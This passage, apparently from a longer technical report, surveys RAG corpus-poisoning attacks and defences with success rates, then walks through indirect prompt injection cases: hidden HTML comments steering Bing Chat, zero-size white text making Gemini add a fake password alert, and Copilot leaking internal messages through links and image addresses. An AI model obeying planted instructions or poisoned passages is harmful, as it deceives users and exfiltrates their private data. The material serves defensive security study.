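The researchers counted a success whenever the output contained the attacker's answer, which slightly overstates the attack's success against the stronger models. For example, the attacker's answer to who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* was John Williams. GPT-4 replied that Williams wrote it in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber in ours, and this counted as a success. When the researchers read the Natural Questions answers themselves, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and from 92% to 87% for GPT-3.5.

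The test prompt instructed the model to answer from the passages and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. A model that follows this instruction will repeat a false passage if it has no other passage to use. Many operators want this behaviour because they use RAG to override what the model learned in training.

### Five passages among five, and among twenty

The number of passages the system retrieves makes a large difference to the attack. Suppose all five planted passages rank at the top.

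| Passages retrieved (*k*) | Planted | Other | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |

When the system retrieves five passages (*k* = 5), the five planted ones push every true passage out of the prompt, and the model receives only texts that agree with each other. At *k* = 20, the prompt also has room for fifteen other passages, any of which may contain the right answer.

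Zou and colleagues varied how many of five retrieved passages were planted. For HotpotQA, when the attacker had no access to the retriever, the success rate was 54% with one planted passage, 64% with two, 78% with three, 88% with four and 100% with five. If success depended only on the share of planted passages, five among twenty would succeed about 57% of the time, between the rates for one and two among five. With 50 retrieved passages (*k* = 50), the measured rate was 41%.

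However, the share can't be the whole explanation. In *TRIS*, a study of defences, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) reran the attack, also with five passages, Contriever and *k* = 50, but with GPT-3.5 writing the answers. It succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions, more than twice the earlier rate at the same share. The rates were 67% for Natural Questions and 64% for MS-MARCO. The two groups used different answering models, and Bin Munir and colleagues searched only a subset of Wikipedia for at least one of the datasets, which may have left the planted passages with less competition. The order of the passages could also matter. Planted passages that begin with the question tend to rank near the top, and a model that gives more weight to what it reads first would favour them even in a long prompt.

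### One document instead of five

Planting five passages that make the same false claim takes more work than planting one and is more likely to attract attention, so later attacks use a single document per question. When the system retrieves five passages (*k* = 5), that document must lead the model to the false answer even when it appears alongside up to four true passages.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack whose planted text describes the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) present AuthChain, which supports a false claim with a chain of evidence and attributes the claim to an authority. They designed it to work on questions that require several steps, and report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks on six language models. They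 tested it mainly on factual questions and public collections such as Wikipedia.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in an invented news story. In one example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. According to the planted document, earlier cast lists named Greg Wise (the correct answer), but newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error and several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. The true passages no longer contradict the document, because the story attributes them to the earlier error. To a model, the document looks like a correction, and a RAG system is supposed to prefer newer information to older.

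Lu and colleagues tested all of these attacks with one document per question on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of success rates across the models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
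| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG is less than half as effective when only one of its passages is planted. The other attacks make up much of the difference by changing the document's content.

These figures are weak evidence about retrieval because the collections were tiny. Lu and colleagues kept only the genuine passages that belonged to their 100 questions and added 100 planted documents. For Natural Questions, this left 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half the collection was planted. When scoring retrieval, they also counted any planted document as a hit, even if it was written for another question.

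MS-MARCO was the most realistic of the three tests, with 9,139 genuine passages. At least one ToxicRAG document appeared in the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63%. For PoisonedRAG, the figures were 88% and 34–43%. ToxicRAG's documents were harder to retrieve, probably because they don't begin with a copy of the question, but when they appeared, the model nearly always gave the attacker's answer. Weaker retrieval could reduce ToxicRAG's success more in a collection of millions, where more genuine passages could outrank its documents.

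ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues ran each test once and can't guarantee that every attack faced the same questions. The same language model wrote the ToxicRAG documents and judged whether the attacks had worked. A later comparison of retrievers appears to use the same settings as the main test, but ToxicRAG scored 71% on Natural Questions instead of 88%, and 70% on HotpotQA instead of 80%. Its lead over the best rival for that model was only 5 points on Natural Questions and 11 on HotpotQA. The gap between PoisonedRAG and the best single-document attacks on Natural Questions is a firmer result. It was at least 40 points for every model except one, where it was 36 to 45.

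### Slanted answers and refusals

Some attackers may want to sway readers' opinions rather than mislead them about facts. In their survey, Xu and colleagues list FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG among the attacks that do this by shifting the stance of the system's answers. An attacker can do this without stating anything false, and may only need to make documents on one side of a dispute outrank those on the other.

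Success is harder to define here because a disputed question has no single correct answer, so a researcher has to compare the answers before and after the attack. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about a proposed tax, and 30 answers support it, 40 are neutral and 30 oppose it. After the attack, 45 support it, 35 are neutral and 20 oppose it. If support counts as +1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1, the average rises from 0 to +0.25. Each answer may still look reasonable to the person who asked, and only someone who saw all 100 would notice the shift.

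Including a chosen message in a planted passage also reduces the number of questions for which it is retrieved. Zhong and colleagues put a chemtrail conspiracy slogan at the start of their passages and let the search change only the rest. One passage with the slogan reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of questions, compared with 84.2% without it. With ten passages, the figures were 59.6% and 98.1%. They measured only whether the retriever returned the slogan, not whether a language model would repeat it or adopt its view.

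Other attacks aim to stop the system from answering. Xu and colleagues list two, Blocker (by Shafran and colleagues) and MutedRAG. The planted document must still meet the retrieval condition, but the generation condition is easier to meet in one respect, because the document doesn't have to make the model give a particular answer. Many RAG systems, including the one Zou and colleagues tested, already have instructions to decline when the passages don't support an answer, and a planted document can exploit this by making the evidence look unusable.

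A refusal is less damaging than a believable falsehood, but it is easier to mistake for an ordinary failure. Even without an attack, Zou and colleagues' system failed to answer 17–30% of questions correctly. If some of those failures were refusals, an operator who saw a few more refusals would have little reason to suspect a planted document.

### Who can add a document

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can write to the collection. An attacker could do this through a public wiki or a company account, and Zou and colleagues also suggest publishing web pages that the operator will collect. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

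The Wikipedia experiment doesn't fully test whether an attacker could plant text by editing Wikipedia. The researchers added their passages to a stored copy of Wikipedia as separate entries containing only the planted text. A real attacker would have to insert the text into an article and hope that nobody removed it before the operator copied the page. The operator's program would then cut the article into passages of 100 words. The planted text might be split between two passages, or share one with genuine sentences that make it a weaker match for the question. An attacker who publishes a whole web page has more control over the surrounding text, but the operator has to choose to include the page.

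Anyone with an account may find it easier to add a file to a company's internal collection, though it is also easier to trace who uploaded it. Chang and colleagues note that AuthChain has not been tested on private collections with strict access controls, or on specialist collections where someone verifies the content.

### Whether the attacker can foresee the question

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to anticipate the question but not its exact wording, even though the attack copies the question into the planted passage. Zou and colleagues planted the passages, then had GPT-4 rephrase each question in five ways. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 87% of the rephrased questions for Natural Questions, 93% for HotpotQA and 79% for MS-MARCO.

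An attacker can easily foresee some questions, such as whether a certain company is in financial trouble or which brand of a product is best, but misleading people on a whole subject is harder. In Pan and colleagues' results, passages altered without knowledge of the questions did much less damage than those aimed at the answers. Zhong and colleagues' passages work on unseen questions, but *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that their method assumes access to a complete set of training questions.

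Newer attacks try to work without a set of known user questions. Xu and colleagues describe MIRAGE, which invents different kinds of users and generates the questions they might ask, and GASLITE, which targets any question about a chosen concept. UniC-RAG groups many target questions and writes a few texts to cover them all. These methods make broad attacks easier to plant, although the attacker still has to guess the subject correctly.

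### Newer models and more complex systems

Systems that do more than retrieve once and answer are somewhat harder to attack. Zou and colleagues tested the attack on Self-RAG, which trains a model to decide when to use retrieved text and to assess its own output, and CRAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages. Without access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 73–87% of questions against Self-RAG and 74–78% against CRAG. Relevance checks can remove few of the planted passages, because those passages are highly relevant to the question. The attack was least successful against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, succeeding on 72% of questions in Natural Questions, 58% in HotpotQA and 52% in MS-MARCO. An agent that searches in its own words may find passages that the attacker didn't plan for.

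There is less evidence on newer language models. Zou and colleagues used models from 2023, and Bin Munir and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues tested more recent but small models. Of these, Qwen3-4B was the most easily misled by a single PoisonedRAG passage, or nearly the most, on all three datasets, so newer models are not necessarily harder to mislead.

The closest evidence for a larger model comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that distractors hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro badly on one dataset and hardly at all on another. This finding applies only to the generation condition. The retrieval condition doesn't depend on the language model, so if an operator replaces the model but keeps the same retriever and collection, the system will still fetch the same planted passages.

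## Defences against planted documents

Most defences against planted documents work between retrieval and the answer, and assume that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages. A defence with certified robustness has a proof, based on this assumption, that the output stays correct as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues present RobustRAG as the first RAG defence with such a proof in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024).

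### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all passages in one prompt, so a single planted passage can change how it interprets the others. RobustRAG has the model read each passage separately.

1. Retrieve *k* passages (ten by default).
2. Ask the model the question once for each passage, showing it only that passage. It may reply that it doesn't know.
3. Combine the answers by a rule that a few of them can't overturn.

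For multiple-choice questions, the defence takes a majority vote of the answers the model gives from each passage. Suppose an attacker can plant at most two of the ten passages. Two planted passages would push out the two lowest-ranked honest ones and leave eight. Because the model reads each passage separately, the planted ones cannot change the answers it gives from those eight.

| Answer | Votes from eight honest passages | Worst case with two planted votes |
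|---|---|---|
| Everest | 5 | 5 |
| K2 | 2 | 4 |
| Don't know | 1 | 1 |

The attacker does best by giving both votes to K2, which still loses. A new answer, such as Mount Fuji, would get only two votes. If *a* honest passages support the leading answer, *b* support the runner-up and the attacker plants *m*, the runner-up can reach at most *b* + *m*, so the leader is safe when

*a* − *b* > *m*

If Everest had only four votes, the attacker could force a tie and the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof makes no assumption about what the planted passages contain, so it also covers attackers who know the whole system and attacks nobody has invented yet.

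The calculation starts from passages known to be honest. It also requires the correct answer, because a vote can be secure and still be wrong. An operator can therefore use it to measure how robust the system is on a set of test questions, but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

### Written answers

A simple vote doesn't work for written answers, because it would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. RobustRAG can instead collect the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer. It keeps the keywords that occur in at least μ answers and asks the model to answer again from those keywords alone, without any passages. The threshold is

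μ = min(α × *n*, β)

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 for short answers. With ten answers, μ is 2, so a keyword from one planted passage disappears unless an honest answer also contains it. To certify a question, the researchers find the keywords close enough to the threshold for the attacker to decide whether they appear. They then run the model on every combination of those keywords and require a correct answer each time. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they count the question as uncertified.

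Another version combines the passages while the model is writing. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives that word when reading each passage alone. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, so one planted passage can't displace a word that leads by more than 1. For long answers, when the lead is small, the program can instead use the word the model would have written without the passages.

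### Certified accuracy and its cost

The researchers tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each dataset, using passages from Google Search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no attack and the percentage certified against one planted passage among ten. The short-answer rows use the keyword method. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news.

| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | RobustRAG, certified |
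|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA short answer | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA multiple choice | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5, RealtimeQA short answer | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |

RobustRAG reduced ordinary accuracy slightly for Llama 2 and by 4 to 9 points for GPT-3.5. The drop was larger for short biographies, which GPT-3.5 scored from 0 to 100. The average score for biographies written by GPT-3.5 itself fell from 76.6 to 59.4, with a certified score of 24.0. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The slowdown stayed below tenfold because each prompt contained only one passage.

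A question is uncertified if the proof fails for it, but a real attack on it may still fail. In a test with ordinary RAG, a single planted passage that repeated a false claim ten times cut Llama 2's accuracy on RealtimeQA short answers from 61% to 9%. With RobustRAG, accuracy stayed at 64%. The best possible attack would leave it between the certified minimum of 34% and the measured 64%.

### Where the guarantee fails

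RobustRAG can't help when planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that contain the answer. With five planted passages among ten, certified accuracy fell to zero. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, so a vote would have produced the false answer.

If only one honest passage can answer a question, these defences can't guarantee a correct answer even against a single planted passage. A vote would tie at one each. With the keyword method, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.4, so the honest and false keywords both pass, and the model has to choose between them.

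The certification procedure printed in the paper misses this case because it checks only keywords that occur in honest answers. With one planted passage and α at 0.2, the threshold is low enough for a new false keyword to survive whenever four or fewer honest passages produce an answer. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers' code handled such questions. If the code follows the printed procedure, some of the certified figures for short answers are too high. The multiple-choice figures don't have this problem because they rely on the vote.

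The guarantee is also weaker against someone who can edit legitimate documents, for example on a wiki. Each edit can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, so to withstand *m* edits, the lead among the original ten passages must exceed 2*m*. For another small model, Mistral-7B, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA short answers was 38% against an added passage and 28% against an edited one.

RobustRAG has trouble with questions that combine facts from several passages, even without an attack. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, the model can't work out where the film's director was born from either passage alone. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG with three small models on such questions from HotpotQA. Without an attack, it answered 55–57% correctly, compared with 71–76% for ordinary RAG. Attacks with one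 planted passage succeeded on 23–34% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 6–18% of those from Natural Questions.

Putting several passages in each group helps only if related passages end up together, and it leaves fewer votes. Results on HotpotQA also depend heavily on how researchers set up the method. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version and got 5% of answers right under attack on 100 questions, but 53% when they repeated that setting on 30 questions. They couldn't reconcile the two results.

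None of these experiments tested questions on which honest sources disagree. RobustRAG would count votes the same way on such questions, so a close split among honest sources would let the attacker decide the answer.

### Filtering passages before the model reads them

An operator can instead try to remove planted passages and give the model the rest in one prompt. Bin Munir and colleagues built TRIS to do this with three filters.

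- **Cluster filter:** A second neural network turns the 50 retrieved passages into vectors, and a program sorts them into three groups of similar passages and keeps the largest.
- **Prefix filter:** A program removes any passage whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question.
- **Memory check:** A language model answers the question from memory, then compares each passage with that answer. It rejects strong contradictions unless there is evidence of a genuine update, and keeps any passage it can't judge.

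By default, TRIS applies the cluster and prefix filters to every question and adds the memory check only when the two filters disagree. With five planted passages among the 50, PoisonedRAG's success rate was between 64% and 87% without TRIS. TRIS cut it to 3% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS-MARCO.

Most of this protection depends on PoisonedRAG putting the question at the start of each planted passage. On Natural Questions, the prefix filter alone cut the attack's success rate to 4%. When Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question instead, nearly all the planted passages still reached the top 50, but the prefix filter caught almost none of them. The attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions targets and 44% of HotpotQA targets.

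Running the memory check on every passage lowered the Natural Questions figure to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question to a process that otherwise took about a third of a second. The attacker in these tests knows the design but not the second network or the exact thresholds. The researchers leave stronger attackers to future work.

Using an independent network for the cluster filter, instead of the retriever's own vectors, made little difference. On paraphrased attacks on Natural Questions, the success rate was 32% with the independent network and 33% with the retriever's vectors. The independent network was meant to help because attackers tailor passages to one retriever, so a different network should represent them differently.

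TRIS has not been usefully tested against single-document attacks. One PoisonedRAG passage among 50 never succeeded even without a defence, so that result cannot show whether TRIS helps. A ToxicRAG document would be a harder test, because the prefix filter would probably miss it and the memory check might accept its supposed correction as a genuine update.

The researchers also ran no test in which honest sources disagreed. They did try ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. The memory check gave no verdict on any of the ten and removed none of the 50 honest passages. Outdated information in the model's memory would be a greater risk, since the model may reject a true passage that contradicts it.

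### Measuring agreement geometrically

Quan and colleagues look for planted passages by measuring how each passage changes an encoder's internal representation of the question. The encoder is a neural network separate from the model that writes the answer.

1. Run the encoder on the question alone, then on the question with each passage. Subtract the first vector from each of the others to get the shift that each passage causes.
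2. Keep the dimensions that respond most, shorten unusually long shifts, and subtract the average shift, which mainly reflects the shared topic.
3. Find the geometric median of the resulting vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to them.
4. Score each passage by how far its direction differs from that of the median and of its nearest neighbours, and discard the outliers. Pass at most half of the retrieved passages to the language model.

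The geometric median resists outliers better than an average does. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3, while the average is 22.

When one of ten passages was a PoisonedRAG passage, the attack succeeded on 3–11% of questions with the defence and 32–61% without one, across three datasets and three models. The defence's effect on accuracy without an attack varied. Mistral-7B lost no accuracy on MS-MARCO, but Llama 3.1 fell from 86% to 72% there and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA. With Llama 3.1 on MS-MARCO, slightly more attacks succeeded against a rival filter, TrustRAG (8% against 5%), but the model answered 89% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 71%. An operator who cares about correct answers overall might prefer TrustRAG.

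RAGSentinel comes with a theorem that it removes every planted passage if fewer than half of the passages are planted and their vectors are far from the honest ones. The second condition is very strict. Step 2 subtracts the average from all ten vectors, so they add up to zero. If one is planted, the average of the nine honest vectors is therefore a ninth as long as the planted one. The theorem requires that average to be more than 1.25 times as long as the greatest distance between any two honest vectors, so the planted vector must be over 11 times as long as that distance. Honest passages rarely resemble each other so closely, so the theorem probably covers few real questions.

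Quan and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks, which chose planted passages to get past particular steps. They report that attack success on HotpotQA rose from 8% to at most 11%. The attackers knew the method but had no access to the encoder. Since the default encoder is a public model, an attacker might guess which one is used and test passages on it. The researchers leave direct access to the encoder as an open problem.

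The main tests used single planted passages, but not the documents that AuthChain or ToxicRAG would generate, and they didn't include honest disagreement between sources. The method detects passages that differ from the majority, and an honest minority view may differ in the same way as a planted passage.

### Limiting attention between passages

A model can also keep passages partly separate within one prompt. Its attention heads normally draw on earlier text when processing each passage, so a planted passage can affect how the model represents the genuine ones that follow. Blocking attention between passages prevents this without requiring a separate run for each passage.

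However, the model still draws on all the passages when it writes the answer, so a persuasive false passage can influence the answer. Blocking attention between passages therefore doesn't provide RobustRAG's guarantee, which also depends on the voting rule. In 2026, Dekel and colleagues proposed a defence based on sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the others. Kukreja and colleagues' experiment with blocked attention heads is only indirect evidence for such defences, because it used irrelevant text rather than planted falsehoods.

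### Finding the passage behind an answer

If a planted document gets past the filters, the operator has to find and delete it, or it will mislead the next person who asks. RAGForensics does this after a user reports a wrong answer, by giving a language model that answer and asking it to find the passages responsible.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to find the false answer before the system gives it. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". The influence of token *i* is the length of a gradient:

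influence of *i* = ‖∇ log *P*(phrase | passage)‖

TRACE takes the gradient with respect to the token's vector, so a high value means that a small change to that vector would greatly change the probability. It selects the five most influential tokens in each of five passages, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and looks for those that recur in at least three or four passages. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:", and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur.

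At its most sensitive setting, TRACE flagged 95–100% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three small models, compared with 85–99% for RAGForensics. It was also faster, taking 1 to 9 seconds per question, compared with 5 to 17. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, and the researchers ran RAGForensics on the same small models, which may have put it at a disadvantage. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, TRACE identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

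At a balanced setting, TRACE detected more than 80% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions. False alarms are more likely when several genuine passages agree, because TRACE looks for a repeated answer and cannot check whether that answer is true. Chen and colleagues tested this with 17 sets of genuine passages, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of cases across three models.

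Because TRACE depends on repetition, it should also miss most single-document attacks, where the false answer appears in only one passage. Its main experiments used five standard PoisonedRAG passages per question. An attacker who knew about TRACE might try wording the false answer differently in each one. RAGForensics doesn't depend on repetition in this way, but somebody has to notice the wrong answer first.

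### Scoring sources by agreement

Search assistants often summarise several web pages that partly contradict each other. Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), proposed in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025), scores each source by how well its claims agree with the other sources' claims. TTS also aims to change what authors write. If agreement with independent sources gets a page into the summary, authors have a reason to check their facts.

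To score a source, TTS drafts a summary from other sources and breaks it into single claims. The source can't influence the claims it is judged on. A language model then records whether each source supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. For source *i* and another source *j*, the score is

average of [*S*(*i*, *j*, same claim) − *S*(*i*, *j*, different claims)]

where *S* is 1 if both sources take the same position and 0 if they don't or if either is silent. The subtraction removes agreement that has nothing to do with the particular claim. Suppose source B supports claims 1 and 2 and contradicts claims 3 and 4.

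| Source compared with B | Agreement on the same claim | Average agreement on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the same positions as B | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C supports every claim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D takes the opposite position each time | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

C agrees with B half the time but scores zero, because it would give the same response to any claim. TTS averages each source's scores against all the other sources, removes the source if its average is below a threshold (0.06 in the tests), and writes the final summary from the remaining sources.

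Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on sets of LLM-written sources, most of them reliable, with one false source and one containing an instruction to the summariser. With TTS, the share of summaries with the right answer rose from 25.1% to 72.3% on Natural Questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on ClashEval, a set of questions on six topics. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported gave 38.6% and 38.4% on the same two sets. TTS cost about 7 cents per question, so they suggest running it on a sample of questions to build up reputations for sources.

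The tests of TTS also included four sources that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring raised these sources' scores because they agreed with each other, while TTS scored them near zero. A careful attacker would avoid such an obvious pattern and could instead plant several pages that support the true claims but share one lie. TTS would treat their agreement as informative and raise their scores. The theory behind TTS does not cover this case because it assumes that sources make their errors independently.

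Complete agreement is also a problem for the formula. If every source supports every claim, they agree on different claims as often as on the same one, so they all score zero. An operator would need a separate rule for questions on which no sources disagree.

### A lone truthful source

Suppose ten websites repeat an old press release saying that a factory will stay open, while a local newspaper correctly reports that it has closed. TTS would draw most of its claims from the websites, and the newspaper would contradict those about the factory staying open. Jiang and colleagues accept that agreement alone gives no reason to favour a single source over ten that contradict it.

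Whether TTS removes the newspaper depends on how much else the newspaper reports. In the table above, D scored badly because it disagreed about everything. If D had contradicted only claim 1 and otherwise agreed with B, its score would have been 0.33, well above the threshold. A short report that covered only the closure would probably be removed.

TTS can also exclude a truthful source that contradicts no other source. Jiang and colleagues point out that when no other source mentions a claim, TTS counts this as silence rather than contradiction. But silence earns no points, so a page containing only new information would score zero and fall below the threshold.

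Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. In their method, a source's weight affects the scores of the sources compared with it, but not its own score. If ten websites disagreed with a reputable newspaper, a high weight for the newspaper would lower the websites' scores, but the newspaper's score would still depend on its agreement with those websites. To protect the newspaper, the operator would have to exempt trusted sources from removal or add each source's reputation to its own score. The researchers also ran a small case study on real web pages with conflicting information, but their main results come from sets in which the reliable sources all paraphrased the same correct answer.

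## Hidden instructions in emails and logs that are summarised

Many defences against planted documents compare several passages and discard the ones that don't fit. These defences don't help an assistant summarising a single email, because it has nothing to compare the email with. Anyone who knows the recipient's address can send an email containing text formatted so that the recipient doesn't see it but the model still reads it.

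### What the reader sees and what the model receives

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that a chatbot's attacker was the person typing into it.

Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Users could open Bing Chat in a sidebar of the Edge browser and let it read the page they were viewing. The researchers put their instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display. Bing Chat followed the instructions while the user saw an ordinary page.

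One comment instructed Bing Chat to summarise search results incorrectly, without specifying the errors. Another described a person with conservative or liberal views and requested answers that this person would agree with. Bing Chat's answers then leaned towards those views on political topics that the comment hadn't mentioned. A third instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card. The comment didn't explain how, but Bing Chat added that the offer was only valid for a limited time, a common trick in scams.

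Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a prompt designed to bypass its rules, but it followed such prompts when they came from a web page, and usually kept following them for the rest of the conversation. The researchers also built a mock email assistant and showed that one email could make it forward the planted instructions to the user's contacts. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates.

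In emails too, the reader may not see all the text that the model receives. Most emails are written in HTML, which sets the size and colour of the text. If the sender sets the size to zero or puts white text on a white background, the mail program shows an empty space. A summariser usually receives the HTML or text that a program has extracted from it. Simple extraction deletes the HTML tags and comments but keeps white text, because it is stored like any other text.

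Whether the attack works depends partly on where the instruction is hidden. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made 141 pairs of web pages. The two pages in each pair had the same visible content, but one had an instruction hidden in one of eight places, chosen at random. Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, wrote a one-paragraph summary of each page from its full code and visible text. The researchers then read the summaries to see whether the instruction had affected them.

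| Hiding place | Successes, Llama 4 Scout | Successes, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Description tag in the page's header | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |
| The other four places | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 140 | 41 (29%) | 22 (16%) |

If the researchers used the eight places about equally often, each had 17 or 18 pages, and the description tag worked on Llama almost every time. Text in a block the browser is told not to display never worked, although the models received it in the page's code, as they did the comments. The paper doesn't explain why.

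In the published example, the hidden instruction told the model to write its summary in the style of a pirate, and Llama or Gemma did so. A reader would notice this immediately. The page's visible text was also meaningless business jargon, so the model had little else to work with. The experiment shows that hidden text reaches a summariser and can influence it, but getting a model to write like a pirate is much easier than getting it to make a believable false statement.

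Verma and Yadav also measured how similar in meaning the two summaries in each pair were. The average was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, where 1 means identical. Gemma followed only about half as many instructions as Llama, so most of the difference between summaries probably came from ordinary variation. The paper doesn't compare two summaries of the same clean page, which would have provided a baseline.

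### A false security alert in Gemini

A more realistic attack turns the summary itself into the phishing message. In July 2025, the bug-bounty platform 0DIN published a demonstration of this against Google's Gemini, submitted by an unnamed researcher (Figueroa, 2025, *Phishing For Gemini*).

1. The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an instruction in white text of size zero. The instruction asks Gemini to end its response with a warning that the user's password has been stolen, along with a phone number to call.
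2. The email contains no link or attachment, so a spam filter has less to detect.
3. The recipient opens the email and clicks the button to summarise it.
4. Gemini reads the hidden text and adds the warning to its summary.
5. The recipient takes the warning for one of Google's own and calls the number, where the attacker asks for the password.

The attacker put the instruction inside a made-up tag that labelled it as coming from an administrator. Figueroa claims that Gemini gives such text higher priority. This is plausible, but the post includes no test of the same instruction without the tag and no success rate for the attack.

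According to IT Brew's *In summary* (2025), Google replied that it was constantly strengthening its defences by training its models against such attacks. A spokesperson added that the company hadn't yet seen anyone use the method in a real attack. Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive reproduced the attack on 15 July, five days after the post appeared. In his test, however, Gemini's summary began with "This email includes a hidden warning in the signature." It included the attacker's warning but also described it as hidden, which would make many readers suspicious.

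Dennis Xu, an analyst at Gartner, objected to looking for white text, asking what would happen if the attacker used grey text or put a visible command in a 20-page email. Few people who ask for a summary of 20 pages will read all of them, so the attacker may not need to hide the command.

### Three ways to ask Copilot for a summary

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar weakness, but its behaviour depended on where the user asked for the summary. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security firm Permiso in March 2026, describes tests of three interfaces. When a test email contained little more than an instruction to repeat a nonsense phrase, Copilot treated it as suspicious and refused to summarise it. The testers then added ordinary text to the email.

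| Where the user asked | What Copilot did with the longer email |
|---|---|
| Summarize button in Outlook | Sometimes wrote a normal summary, sometimes included fragments of the planted text |
| Chat pane in Outlook | Mostly ignored the instruction or refused, but followed it in some email programs |
| Copilot in Teams | Wrote a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end |

Permiso doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. The table does show that testing one interface can't establish that a product is safe. Users probably don't know that the same assistant is more cautious in one interface than in another, and someone who gets a refusal in Outlook may try again in Teams.

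The testers then replaced the nonsense phrase with a fake security alert and a link. Copilot can search a user's work messages and files, so they tried instructing it to look up the user's last two Teams messages with a particular colleague. Copilot replied that it would search for them, and in some cases it put recent internal messages into the link. If the user clicked the link, their browser would send the messages to the attacker's server as part of the web address.

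Permiso adds that this doesn't guarantee a theft, because the user has to click the link and a company's other security software may block it. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour five days after Permiso reported it in January, finished rolling out a fix on 11 March, and listed the flaw in the public register of software flaws the next day.

EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, didn't need the click. The attacker sent an email and waited for the recipient to ask Copilot about something related. Copilot fetched the email along with the recipient's own documents, as any RAG system would, and followed the email's instructions to put private information from the model's context into the web address of an image. When the recipient's browser displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft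 fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said no customers had been affected.

### Changing an invoice

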